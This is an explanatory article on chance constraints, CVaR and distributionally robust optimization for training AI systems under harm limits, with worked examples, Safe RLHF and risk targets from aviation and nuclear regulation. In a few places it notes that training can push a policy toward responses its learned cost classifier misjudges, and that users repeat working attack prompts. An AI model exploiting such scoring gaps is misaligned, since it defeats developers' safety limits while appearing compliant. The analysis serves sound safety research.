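# Chance-constrained and distributionally robust optimization for training AI systems under safety constraints

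## Probabilistic constraints in optimization and in AI training

Chance-constrained optimization, a branch of operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), looks for the best decision subject to a requirement that may fail only with a small probability the planner chooses in advance. Planners seldom know the probabilities exactly, so distributionally robust optimization (DRO) looks for a decision that performs acceptably under every distribution in a plausible set. Both fields grew out of everyday planning problems, such as how much heating oil to refine before a winter of unknown severity. They are relevant to AI because training a model is also an optimization problem, and a developer who wants serious harm from the trained system to be rare must express that goal in a form an algorithm can use. A constraint that is too loose can let bad outcomes continue regularly,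 while one that is too strict can produce a system that satisfies it by doing almost nothing.

### Training under a limit

A neural network computes its output from its input and a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To train the network, the developer picks a score that rises as the network does its job better, and an algorithm changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that should raise the score. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the consequences of its own actions, the score is the expected reward. The trained system is then a policy, which is a rule that turns a situation or prompt into an action or response. If θ stands for the weights and J(θ) for the expected reward of the policy with those weights, the goal of plain training is to find the θ that maximizes J(θ).

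Each outcome has a cost C, which measures harm, as well as a reward. The developer can add a penalty, which changes the goal to J(θ) minus c times the average cost, where c is fixed. Or the developer can impose a constraint, which leaves the reward unchanged and rules out every policy whose cost exceeds a stated limit.

A penalty is easier to run than a constraint, and it may be the better tool for a preference. For requirements that are not negotiable, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that a penalty is often the wrong default. Setting the coefficient c to 3, for example, does not specify how much harm the finished system will do, so the developer can find out only by training the system and measuring the harm. In one of their tests, a network had to do without at least half of its weights. Finding a coefficient that met this target without overshooting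 it took seven full training runs, where a constrained method can need only one. Penalties also make accountability harder, because lowering a coefficient loosens the requirement just as raising a stated limit would, but passes for routine tuning instead of being a visible change to the requirement.

Their most telling example is a toy problem in which no coefficient works. The task is to minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε is between 0 and 1. The solution is the point where sin x = ε. Replacing the constraint with a penalty changes the objective to cos x + c sin x. The minimum is then at x = π/2 for every c below 1, which violates the constraint, and at x = 0 for every c above 1, which satisfies the constraint with slack but makes cos x as large as possible. If sin x represents harm, tuning c gives the developer either a harmful system or an overly cautious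 one, but never the best system within the harm limit. It is hard to say how often real training problems have this shape because, as Ramirez and colleagues point out, checking would require solving the constrained problem first.

### Means, chances and tails

Cost varies from case to case, so a constraint has to specify which feature of the cost it limits. Suppose a developer sets a threshold τ of 25 and runs a policy for 100 episodes, each a complete attempt at a task. Ninety episodes have a cost of 0 and ten have a cost of 100. The average cost is 10, so the policy satisfies a constraint that limits average cost to τ. It would violate a constraint that allows at most 5% of episodes to exceed τ, because 10% of them do.

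An expected-cost constraint limits the average, written E[C]:

E[C] ≤ τ

The average here is 10, so the policy passes. It would still pass if 25 of every 100 episodes went as badly as these ten.

A chance constraint limits how often the cost exceeds the threshold. The developer chooses a tolerated rate α and requires

Prob(C > τ) ≤ α

Ten episodes in a hundred have a cost above 25, so the policy just meets the chance constraint at α = 10% and fails it at α = 5%. The size of the excess doesn't matter, so the result would be the same if each of the ten had a cost of a million.

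Value at risk (VaR) restates this requirement as a level of cost, the level that outcomes exceed in no more than a share α of cases:

VaR(α) = the smallest t for which Prob(C ≤ t) ≥ 1 − α

Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) observe in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* that a chance constraint is a limit on VaR. In the example, VaR at 10% is 0 because nine in ten episodes have zero cost, but at 9% it is 100. Changing α by one percentage point can therefore make the same policy look perfectly safe or very unsafe by this measure.

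Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of cases:

CVaR(α) = the minimum over t of ( t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α )

In this formula, t is a trial cut-off, and the expectation is the average amount by which costs exceed it. Dividing by α spreads that excess over only the worst fraction α of cases. With t = 0 the average excess is 10, and 10 divided by 0.1 is 100. No other cut-off gives a lower total, so CVaR at 10% is 100, four times the threshold, and the policy fails. CVaR is never smaller than VaR at the same α, so a policy whose CVaR stays below τ also meets the chance constraint. This makes CVaR a convenient and cautious substitute for the chance constraint, but a policy can meet the chance constraint and still fail the CVaR one, as it does in these hundred episodes.

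All of these quantities presuppose that the developer knows how costs are distributed. A hundred episodes supply only an estimate, the nominal distribution. An ambiguity set is a collection of distributions that the developer regards as possible, and a robust version of the chance constraint must hold for all of them:

Prob(C > τ) ≤ α under every distribution in the ambiguity set

Suppose an ambiguity set contains distributions in which 8% to 12% of episodes are unsafe. If the limit is α = 10%, the policy passes under the nominal distribution but fails the robust constraint, which must hold for every distribution in the set. Some ambiguity sets contain every distribution that matches a few known facts, such as a mean and a variance, while others contain every distribution within a distance r of the nominal one. At r = 0, the set contains only the nominal distribution. As r grows, more policies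 fail, including some that would have been harmless in use.

### The constrained Markov decision process and the Lagrange multiplier

Reinforcement learning has a standard way of writing such limits. A Markov decision process describes a system that moves from state to state, choosing an action and collecting a reward at each step, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost at each step and a limit on the expected total:

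maximize J(θ) subject to E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ τ

The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later costs count for less. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, developed the theory for engineering problems in which one controller has several goals, such as low delay and high throughput. Twenty years later Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for systems that must avoid harm while learning. This standard form constrains a mean, so what we saw about means in the example of the hundred episodes applies here too.

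The usual way to solve a CMDP is a Lagrange multiplier, which *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as the most widely used technique in the field. The multiplier λ is an adjustable price on cost. Training alternates between two moves: improve the policy at the current price, then correct the price by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η · (measured average cost − τ))

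where η is a small step size. While the constraint is violated the price climbs, and once there is slack it falls. During the policy's move, λ is just a number, so the developer can use any ordinary algorithm and train on reward minus λ times cost, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) explains. A fixed penalty is what remains if η is zero and the price never moves.

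The policy with ten bad episodes has an average cost of 10, below the threshold of 25, so with η = 0.01 the multiplier falls by 0.15 at each update until it reaches zero. Training then ignores cost until the average exceeds 25. The multiplier is correctly enforcing the constraint it was given, so removing the ten bad episodes would require a different constraint rather than a better multiplier.

In practice, the multiplier may not settle at the right value. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* cites a proof that the method converges to the best policy, but the proof is for the CMDP in its ideal form, with unlimited data. On the cosine problem, Ramirez and colleagues recovered the right answer at every limit they tried, but only after they replaced the simple rule above with a more heavily damped one from control engineering.

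### Where the tools came from

Martin Beale and George Dantzig independently introduced optimization problems with random quantities in 1955, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024). Their programs sought the decision that does best on average. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) addressed the scheduling of heating oil at refineries. The schedule had to maintain a minimum supply despite limited storage and uncertain weather and demand. A plan that meets its requirements in every case can be prohibitively expensive or impossible to find, so a chance constraint requires only that the plan meet them with at least a specified probability. Charnes and Cooper named the approach in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*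 (1963), they looked for conditions under which a planner can convert such a problem into one without randomness.

The early formulation limited the probability of failing each requirement separately, so the probability of failing at least one could be higher. For example, a plan that overfills its storage in 5% of winters and runs short of oil in a different 5% meets a 5% limit on each requirement, but fails in 10% of winters. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied a limit on the probability that any requirement fails, now called a joint chance constraint. András Prékopa then developed much of the theory of these constraints. Prékopa (1973), in *Contributions to the theory of stochastic programming*, used properties of log-concave distributions, a family that includes the normal distribution. For these distributions, in important cases,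 the set of acceptable decisions is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two acceptable decisions is also acceptable.

CVaR came to prominence through finance. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) developed a technique that calculates a portfolio's VaR while minimizing its CVaR, often by linear programming, which can handle very large problems. They also suggested uses outside finance. A sequel, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (2002), covered distributions made up of separate scenarios or a finite sample, such as a hundred test episodes, many with identical costs.

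The idea behind ambiguity sets dates from 1958, the year of the heating-oil paper, when Herbert Scarf worked out how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The worry about excessive caution is almost as old. Hillier (1966), in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, noted that a planner who does not know the shape of a distribution can use a bound that holds for the worst possible one, but warned that the resulting constraints tend to be considerably tighter than necessary. Modern DRO took shape in the 2000s. Nemirovski and Shapiro, for example, extended their methods to ambiguous chance constraints, which must hold for every distribution in a given family.

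These tools have long been in routine use. *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information* (Küçükyavuz and Jiang, 2022) describes power companies that limit the probability of failing to meet peak demand, suppliers that limit the probability of running out of stock, and investors who cap their downside risk. The tolerated probability is typically 5% or less.

### What changes when the decision is a neural network

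The most obvious difference is size. Nemirovski and Shapiro quote a guarantee for a method that imposes the requirement on every case in a random sample. With 200 decision variables, a tolerated violation rate of 1% and a 1% chance that the guarantee itself fails, the sample must contain 285,063 cases. This number grows almost in proportion to the number of variables. For a language model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, the same formula gives about ten trillion cases.

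The formula would not apply anyway, because it assumes a convex problem. Convexity matters because it makes any solution that is best among its neighbours the best overall (Dong, 2026, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*). Neural network training has no such guarantee. A run may end at a policy that breaks the constraint, or at one that meets it but gives up far more reward than necessary, and the developer may have no way of knowing that a better policy existed.

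Hillier assumed that the planner's decision does not affect the probability distribution, which is reasonable for oil because the weather does not depend on a refinery's schedule. The assumption fails in AI training because the policy produces the actions and responses whose costs the constraint limits. Every change to the policy's weights changes the distribution, so cost estimates from earlier in training become outdated.

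A shortage of heating oil can be measured in barrels, but the harm in a paragraph of text has no such unit, so developers train a second model to estimate it. Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, did this for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on scores learned from people's judgments of its responses. They collected separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, then trained a reward model on the helpfulness judgments and a cost model on the harmlessness judgments. They initially sought to limit the cost of every possible response. Because nobody could guarantee that, they instead limited the expected cost and enforced the limit with a Lagrange multiplier. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) criticizes the method for giving no formal guarantee of how likely the trained model is to satisfy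 even this weaker limit.

The related work *BeaverTails* (2023) applied the approach to Alpaca-7B and reported lower cost scores on prompts written to provoke harm, along with higher reward scores. Learned models produced both sets of scores, so the results are stronger evidence that training moved the scores in the intended direction than that it reduced harm. If a cost model gives a dangerous response a score of 0, a mean, a chance constraint and CVaR all count that response as harmless. An ambiguity set helps only if it allows for scoring errors.

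## Stating the constraint: what is random, what counts as a violation, how often is tolerable

The chance constraint Prob(C > τ) ≤ α does not specify what counts as a single case. For a language model, a case could be one response, one conversation, or everything the model writes between release and retirement. For a robot, it could be one action or one episode. The same α allows very different amounts of harm depending on which unit is chosen.

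### The unit of account

If each of n responses independently has a probability p of violating the constraint, the probability of at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 in 10,000, a conversation of 20 responses has about a 0.2% chance of containing a violation. Over 10,000 responses, the chance is 63%. Solving the formula for p shows that a developer who wants at most a 1% chance of any violation in a million responses needs p to be about 1 in 100 million. Dividing 1% by a million gives almost exactly the same answer, and it is safe even if the responses are not independent, because the chance of at least one violation in n responses can never exceed n times p.

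The 63% figure assumes that violations are independent. Suppose instead that they come in bursts of 100, perhaps because one user finds a weakness and repeats it. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but about 99% of stretches of 10,000 responses contain no violation and the rest contain up to 100. A per-response limit doesn't distinguish between these two systems, although a developer might reasonably prefer one to the other.

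An average violation rate hides differences between prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a sampled output shows a given behaviour, and finds that much of the risk in deployment often comes from the queries where this chance is largest. The 99th percentile of elicitation probabilities suggests how high the largest will be among 100 queries, and the 99.99th does the same for 10,000. In an extreme case, one query in 10,000 always produces a harmful response and the others never do. If users' queries are independent draws, the chance of at least one harmful response in 10,000 queries is 63%, the same as if every query had a one-in-10,000 risk. But a developer who tests the model on 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of missing the harmful ones. Sampling each query many times helps when queries produce harmful responses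 only some of the time, since a query that does so 1% of the time looks harmless in most single tries but usually produces a harmful response within a few hundred.

The natural unit for the constraint is the one in which the harm happens. If a user can extract dangerous instructions in ten pieces, each harmless alone, a limit per response will miss the harm, but a limit per conversation may catch it. The public probably cares about the whole deployment, but a training algorithm cannot sample deployments. The practical course is to set a limit on violations for the whole deployment and convert it into a rate for a unit the developer can sample.

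### Three meanings of "with probability 95%"

A developer who promises that a policy is safe "with probability 95%" might mean that 95% of the cases it handles in use are safe. This is a chance constraint with α = 5%, which allows 50,000 violations per million cases.

The developer might instead be talking about the data. Training and testing use a finite sample, and an unlucky sample can make a bad policy look good. A 95% guarantee of this kind holds for 95% of the samples the developer could have drawn, and the remaining 5% is the confidence failure rate δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* gives this kind of guarantee.

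The 95% might instead be a degree of belief. After seeing the data, the developer thinks it 95% likely that some unknown quantity, such as the effect of a new rule, is within the safe limit. The quantity has one true value, and the probability describes what the developer knows about it.

*Bayesian safe policy learning with chance constrained optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2025) defines a constraint on beliefs and applies it to the choice of air strike targets in the Vietnam War. US Air Force commanders chose targets partly on the basis of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which used a series of look-up tables to condense 169 survey indicators for each region into a security score from 1 to 5. Regions with low scores had the highest priority. Dell and Querubin had earlier found that the strikes were largely counterproductive and increased insurgent activity. Jia and colleagues investigated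 whether the data available at the time could have produced better tables. Their data covered 1,954 regions, with scores from the last quarter of 1969 and outcomes for safety, economy and civic society from January 1970.

The old system always gave the same score to the same inputs, so there are no data on regions with the same inputs but different scores. Any estimate of the effect of a different score must extrapolate. Jia and colleagues extrapolated with a Bayesian model, which starts from a prior (a distribution representing beliefs before seeing the data) and uses the data to update it to a posterior (the beliefs afterward). Their prior put the average effect of a one-point change in the score at zero.

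For each region and each alternative score, the posterior gives an expected benefit and a probability that the change would make the region's expected outcome worse. The method picks the tables with the largest total expected benefit, provided that the average of those probabilities over all regions is at most α. A region that keeps its old score counts as zero in the average.

In the paper's example, changing a decision would help one group by 10 units on average, with a variance of 100, and another group by 1 unit, with a variance of 0.1. Under normal distributions, the chance of doing harm is about 16% in the group with the large benefit and below 0.1% in the other. If the groups are the same size and α is 5%, the decision can change only for the group with the small benefit, because changing it for the other would add 8 percentage points to the average chance of harm. The constraint therefore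 rules out ten of the eleven units of expected benefit.

The limit had a strong effect in the Vietnam data. The table below shows the results when Jia and colleagues relearned only the final look-up table, with regional safety as the outcome. No region's score changed by more than one point.

| Limit α | Regions scored 2 that move up | Regions scored 3 that move up |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 100% |
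| 0.1 | 46.5% | 94.5% |
| 0.01 | 13.8% | 1.4% |

At the strictest limit, 3.4% of the regions scored 3 even moved down, partly because the tables were not allowed to give better inputs a worse score.

The constraint compares each new score with the old one, so the old system has zero risk by definition, whatever damage it was doing. The policy in the bottom row is therefore not necessarily the safest. If Dell and Querubin are right about the air strikes, the strictest limit mostly preserved a harmful system. Jia and colleagues warn that the method will rarely change a decision when uncertainty is high, even if the expected benefit is large. They say it suits problems where avoiding harm to any subgroup is crucial.

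In simulations with known true effects, a limit of about 0.05 gave better average outcomes than no limit, especially with little data or much noise, because it blocked changes based on chance patterns. The gains reported for Vietnam are the model's own predictions and have no comparable check. The analysis also assumes that one region's score does not affect another region's outcome, which is doubtful if aircraft that spare one village fly to the next.

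The limit also merges two kinds of probability. An average of 10% could mean that a tenth of the regions will certainly be worse off, or that there is a 10% chance that all of them will be. A developer would want to know which, because more data could settle whether a policy has a flaw that affects every region, but would not help the tenth of regions already known to be worse off.

### Whose measure of harm?

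A simulator can record whether a robot has hit something, but for text a chance constraint usually limits only how often a learned cost model or classifier gives a bad score. If a classifier misses a fifth of harmful responses and never flags a harmless one, a policy with 1% of its responses flagged produces harmful responses 1.25% of the time. Training can widen the gap between the flagged and harmful rates by moving the policy towards responses that the classifier misjudges.

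Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, try to fold the classifier's errors into the probability that the constraint limits. Let h be the share of candidate responses that are harmful before any filtering, m the share of harmful responses that the classifier passes as harmless, and s the share of harmless responses that it passes. Bayes' rule gives

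Prob(harmful, given a pass) = m·h / (m·h + s·(1 − h))

Suppose the classifier passes 1% of harmful responses and 90% of harmless ones. If a tenth of the candidates are harmful, a response that passes has a 0.12% chance of being harmful, which is acceptable at α = 1%. If half of them are harmful, the chance rises to 1.1%, which exceeds the limit even though the classifier is the same.

The system estimates this chance for each candidate output, discards those above α, and chooses the best of the rest. If none remain, it uses a default that the developer regards as safe, such as a refusal or braking. m and s come from labelled cases, which Kim and colleagues call internal test data. The user has to supply h, which they set between 85% and 97% in their robot experiments. That range is cautious unless nearly every possible action is dangerous.

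The classifier also trains on the internal test data, so its error rates there will look too low. Kim and colleagues therefore count errors pessimistically, using a margin ξ around the classifier's raw output for each test case. A harmful case counts as passed if any output within the margin would pass, and a harmless case counts as passed only if every output within the margin would. They prove that this gives an upper bound on the chance of harm if the test data cover the possible inputs densely enough and the classifier gives similar outputs for similar inputs.

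It is unclear whether those conditions are plausible for language. The scaling formula from Kim and colleagues gives an upper limit on the expected number of test cases needed. The limit is a constant times e^(−2d), where e is the classifier's permitted error rate, not the mathematical constant, and d is the number of input dimensions. With ten dimensions, halving the error rate multiplies the limit by about a million, and text has far more than ten. The number actually needed may be much smaller. But Kim and colleagues also acknowledge that in practice, including in their experiments, ξ is a setting to tune and may be smaller than the guarantee requires. The guarantee is therefore best regarded as a motivation for the method, and the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

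In the robot experiment, a simulated navigation task, the system had 3 collisions in 10 million actions, while agents trained with a Lagrange multiplier had 1,000 to 3,000 at the same level of reward. The simulator supplied true labels for 5 million safe and 5 million unsafe cases. The unit matters here too. Each episode had 1,000 actions, so the same results are 3 collisions in 10,000 episodes, compared with 1,000 to 3,000. The constraint itself counted unsafe actions, defined as those after which the robot entered a hazard within the next 60 actions, so one collision could account for as many as 60 violations.

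The language experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a small classifier can predict how a larger model will label answers. A model with 1.3 billion weights produced 16 candidate answers to each prompt, and a smaller classifier filtered them. The 7-billion-weight cost model from the *Safe RLHF* project labelled both the internal test data, almost 689,000 cases, and the final answers. Kim and colleagues found that violations stayed below the chosen limits, but they treated the cost model's labels as the truth, so a dangerous answer that it mislabelled as safe counted as a success. Their timing runs used 800 prompts. If the safety test used no more than that, even a perfect result would be compatible with a violation rate of 0.3%, three times the 0.1% limit they used in training.

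Another weakness is that every answer that passes gets the same estimated chance of harm. If the classifier is poor at medical questions and good at everything else, the overall rate of harm can be within α while the rate for medical questions is far above it. A developer could estimate m and s separately for each topic, but this would require many more labelled cases.

### When the decision changes the odds

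The textbook form still uses Hillier's assumption that the decision does not affect the probabilities. In Stanford University's lecture notes *Chance constrained optimization*, the constraint is Prob(f(x, ω) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α, and the distribution of the random quantity ω does not depend on the decision x. A planner can therefore use one sample of winters or share prices to judge every possible plan.

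For a language model there are two random quantities: a prompt q, which comes from a user, and a response y, which the policy generates. The constraint is

Prob(C(q, y) > τ) ≤ α, with q from the users and y from the policy with weights θ

Prompts are close to the classical case because the developer can collect a large set once and reuse it. The distribution of responses, however, depends on θ, so it changes during training. Suppose the old policy gave a harmful answer to some prompt 1% of the time and the updated policy does so 3% of the time. A log of 10,000 old answers to that prompt contains about 100 harmful ones. The developer can sample new answers or weight each of those 100 by three. But weighting fails for a harmful answer so unlikely under the old policy that the log contains no example of it.

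Kim and colleagues avoided the problem in their language experiment by leaving the policy fixed and training only the classifier. This made the statistics much cleaner, but the experiment tested a filter on a finished model, so it is weaker evidence about what would happen if the policy were learning under the constraint.

Even prompts only approximate the classical case, because only the opening prompt of a conversation comes from a distribution that the policy does not influence. The user's second message depends on the model's first response. A robot's actions likewise determine which situations it meets next. Over time, users learn what a system will answer, and attackers abandon the prompts that fail and repeat those that work. Kim and colleagues say that attacks unlike anything in the test data may threaten their guarantee, and they propose continually updating the data and h. *Information-Theoretic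 Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) similarly states that classifiers in general must be retrained on the new distribution to keep the guarantee when the operating domain shifts.

The Vietnam study contains a small example of the difficulty. Jia and colleagues assume that a new scoring system would influence commanders only through its scores. But a commander who noticed that most regions had suddenly moved up a point might well have read a 3 as the old 2, and the estimated benefits would then have been wrong.

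### Choosing the tolerated rate

Lowering α usually worsens the best achievable objective, and it helps to know by how much before choosing. In the Stanford notes' example with ten assets, the best portfolio with no limit on the chance of a loss has an expected return of 10.66% and a 20.3% chance of losing money. Limiting that chance to 5% reduces the expected return to 7.51%. Whether the lower risk is worth the lower return is a judgment rather than a mathematical question, as is the choice of α for an AI system. Other industries have had to make similar choices and have published their figures.

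Aviation measures risk in accidents per flight hour. In the 1970s there were roughly four accidents per million hours worldwide. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* attributes about a tenth of them to aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. The objective for all systems together became less than one per 10 million. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that, assuming a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each gets a hundredth of that allowance, or one per billion hours. The training company Sassofia (2024) gives this as the upper limit for a catastrophic failure condition under the European rules and notes that less severe failures are allowed to be more likely.

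The rules also state the limit in words. Such a failure should be so unlikely that nobody expects it in the entire operational life of all aeroplanes of one type, according to another Sassofia article (2024). This roughly matches the numerical limit. A thousand aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years accumulate 90 million hours, in which one failure condition at the limit would occur 0.09 times on average.

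Limits on nuclear reactor accidents are usually stated per year of operation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff proposed a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor year as a subsidiary objective (NRC, 1997). At that rate, a hundred reactors would average one such accident per century. The NRC also proposed a stricter guideline for its staff to examine, under which the mean frequency of a large release of radioactive material would be below 1 in 1,000,000 per reactor year.

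NRC (1999) explains that the safety goals account for uncertainty implicitly, by applying to the mean of the probability distribution, and that in practice the staff attached no numerical confidence levels to them. This resembles the averaging over beliefs in the Vietnam study and has the same weakness. A plant with a known core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 has the same mean as one with a 10% chance of a frequency of 1 in 1,000 and otherwise almost no risk.

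Copying one of these numbers into an AI constraint would be a mistake, because the units differ. A language model that produces a billion responses a day would still average one violation a day at a rate of one per billion responses. It is more useful to copy the method, which is to decide how much total harm is tolerable, divide it by the amount of use, and then divide the result among the kinds of harm, allowing less for the worse kinds.

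Aviation guidance also goes beyond calculating probabilities. The US Federal Aviation Administration's current guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, includes a calculation of average probability per flight hour. But an earlier circular, *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), also tells designers to assume that any single component can fail on any flight, however improbable the failure, and to ensure that the aircraft can still continue and land safely. An AI developer could likewise assume that the policy will sometimes violate its constraint and limit the harm a single violation can do.

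It may not be possible to know whether a system meets a very small α. The Stanford notes describe 90%, 95% and 99% as the levels of general interest, and call 99.9% "meaningless" unless the user is sure about the tails of the distribution. Data are plentiful in the middle of a distribution and scarce at its extremes, so a statement about one case in a thousand often depends on an assumed shape. Suppose a developer measures the mean and variance of the cost and sets the constraint by assuming a normal distribution, but the costs actually follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same mean and variance. Extreme costs will then be more common than the developer assumed.

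| Rate of violations planned | Actual rate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 1.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.64% |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in 1,000 |

At 5%, the wrong assumption happens to overstate the risk, but it understates the risk by a factor of six at 0.1% and almost a million at the aviation figure.

The warning matters less when the developer can count violations directly. About 3,000 independent cases without a violation are decent evidence for a rate below 0.1%, whatever the shape of the distribution, and a developer can generate that many responses in minutes. Kim and colleagues ran 10 million simulated actions. Counting works only if the test cases resemble those the system will handle in use, which for a chatbot means testing prompts like the ones users will send, including the strange ones.

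Counting violations, however carefully, also cannot confirm a very low rate without an impractical number of tests. Nobody can fly three billion test hours, so aviation engineers calculate tiny probabilities by combining the failure rates of separate components. A neural network has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. If a developer can tolerate a violation in only 1 in 100 million responses, a million test responses without a violation support an upper bound of only about 3 in a million, 300 times the tolerable rate. The developer would have to make up the difference with other safeguards, such as human review or restrictions on what the system can access, or accept a target that the evidence does not support.

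## Choosing between a mean, a chance and a CVaR constraint

A developer who has chosen a unit, a threshold and a tolerated rate must still decide which feature of the cost to limit. Suppose the threshold τ is 1 and the tolerated rate α is 5%, and compare three policies whose cost is zero in most cases. Policy A has a cost of 100 in 4% of cases, policy B has a cost of 1.1 in 6%, and policy C has a cost of 2 in 4%.

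| Policy | Mean cost | Share of cases above τ | CVaR at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (fails) | 4% (passes) | 80 (fails) |
| B | 0.066 (passes) | 6% (fails) | 1.1 (fails) |
| C | 0.08 (passes) | 4% (passes) | 1.6 (fails) |

A passes the chance constraint and B fails it, although A's average cost is about 60 times B's. If the costs are injuries or money, hardly anyone would prefer A. The chance constraint ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold, and training can make this problem worse. If the reward rises when the tolerated 4% of cases become more harmful, the algorithm can make them more harmful without violating the constraint.

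A's CVaR is 80 rather than 100 because the worst 5% of cases consists of the 4% that are harmful and another 1% that are harmless. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that CVaR can differ from the average of the costs above VaR, contrary to popular belief. For A, VaR is 0 and that average is 100.

Policy C shows what the extra caution of CVaR can cost. The developer was willing to tolerate violations in 5% of cases, C has them in 4%, and it still fails. When fewer than a share α of cases have any cost, CVaR is simply the mean divided by α, a fact that *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2026) uses in a proof. A policy that costs c in a share p of cases, with p below α, therefore meets the CVaR constraint when

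p · c ≤ α · τ

The right-hand side here is 0.05, so a policy could incur a cost of 1.25 in 4% of cases, 5 in 1%, or 50 in 0.1%. CVaR penalizes severe harm more heavily but doesn't cap it. A developer who could not accept a cost of 50 even once in a thousand cases would need another constraint.

### What a limit on the mean guarantees

The mean ranks A as worse than B, so it takes severity into account, but many harmless cases can offset a few terrible ones. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a policy can satisfy a limit on the mean and still cause severe harm regularly. If μ is the limit and v is some higher cost that counts as severe, then for any share q with q · v < μ, there is a distribution of costs that meets the limit and has severe cases in a share q.

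To construct one for the proof, let the cost be slightly more than v in a share q of cases and zero in the rest. The mean is then slightly more than q · v. Because q · v is below μ, the excess over v can be made small enough to keep the mean within μ. With a mean limit of 1, for example, a policy could have a cost slightly above 10 in 9.9% of cases.

It could not do so in 11% of cases, however. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality gives

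Prob(C ≥ v) ≤ E[C] / v

This is because cases with harm of v or more add at least v times their share to the mean, and the remaining cases cannot subtract anything. If the mean is at most 1, at most 10% of cases can have harm of 10 or more, and at most 1% can have harm of 100 or more. A limit on the mean therefore restricts how often severe harm occurs, but only loosely, and the construction shows that the mean alone gives no better bound.

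A developer could avoid this by tightening the limit on the mean. If the mean is at most α · τ, the chance constraint holds by Markov's inequality. The CVaR constraint also holds, because the worst share α of cases contributes α times CVaR to the mean, so CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. In the example the limit would have to be 0.05, and all three policies would fail. A policy with a cost of 0.1 in every case would also fail, even though it never comes near the threshold of 1.

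Markov's inequality does not hold in general when costs can be negative. Entesari and Fazlyab study fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), and their cost is the change in the model's loss on each safety example, which is negative when the model improves. Suppose the loss rises by 2 on 60% of examples and falls by 3 on the other 40%. The average change is zero even though most examples got worse. If the loss can never fall by more than 3, the developer can add 3 to every cost and then apply the inequality, but the resulting bound still allows the loss to rise by 2 or more on up to 60% of examples, the same share as in this case. If the costs have no lower limit, the average gives no bound on that share. A learned cost model that gives harmless responses negative scores creates the same problem.

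Trained policies can come close to the worst case. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026), the source of the earlier hundred-episode example, measured the costs of simulated robots that had to avoid hazards. The limit on average cost was 25 per episode. On one navigation task, the constrained policy optimization algorithm averaged 19, but its CVaR at 10% was 139. On a pushing task, a method that penalized CVaR averaged 20 and had a CVaR of 204. Since CVaR at 10% cannot exceed ten times the mean, nearly all of the cost on the pushing task must have fallen in the worst tenth of episodes.

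These results don't show that the choice of constraint was the main problem. The other four algorithms on the navigation task had average costs of 47 to 55, so they failed even the weaker requirement. In simulated running tasks, where the cost was for moving too fast, Tetteh and Fleming found that training with a lower limit on the mean brought CVaR to 25 or less, though they tried this with only one run per setting. An average cost of 2.5 or less would have guaranteed a CVaR of 25 or less.

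For language models, *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) objects that the limit on expected cost in *Safe RLHF* guarantees nothing about the tail, where it says rare but severe harms such as leaks of private data lie. This is strictly true only if the cost scores have no lower bound. With a lower bound, the limit does give a guarantee about the tail, but it may be too weak to be of much use.

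### Harm as a yes-or-no label

Many safety tests of language models record only whether a response was harmful. Let the cost be 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other, and let p be the share of harmful responses. The mean is p. The share of responses above any threshold between 0 and 1 is also p. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, show that

CVaR(α) = the smaller of 1 and p/α

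If p is at least α, the worst fraction α of responses are all harmful, so their average is 1. If p is smaller, only a fraction p/α of them are harmful.

All three constraints are then limits on p. The mean constraint requires p ≤ τ, the chance constraint p ≤ α, and the CVaR constraint p ≤ α · τ. With τ = 0.2 and α = 5%, these limits are 20%, 5% and 1%. The developer could replace any constraint with another by changing a number. If an experiment compared mean and CVaR constraints at the same τ and found fewer harmful labels with CVaR, the only reason might be that CVaR limited p to 1% instead of 20%.

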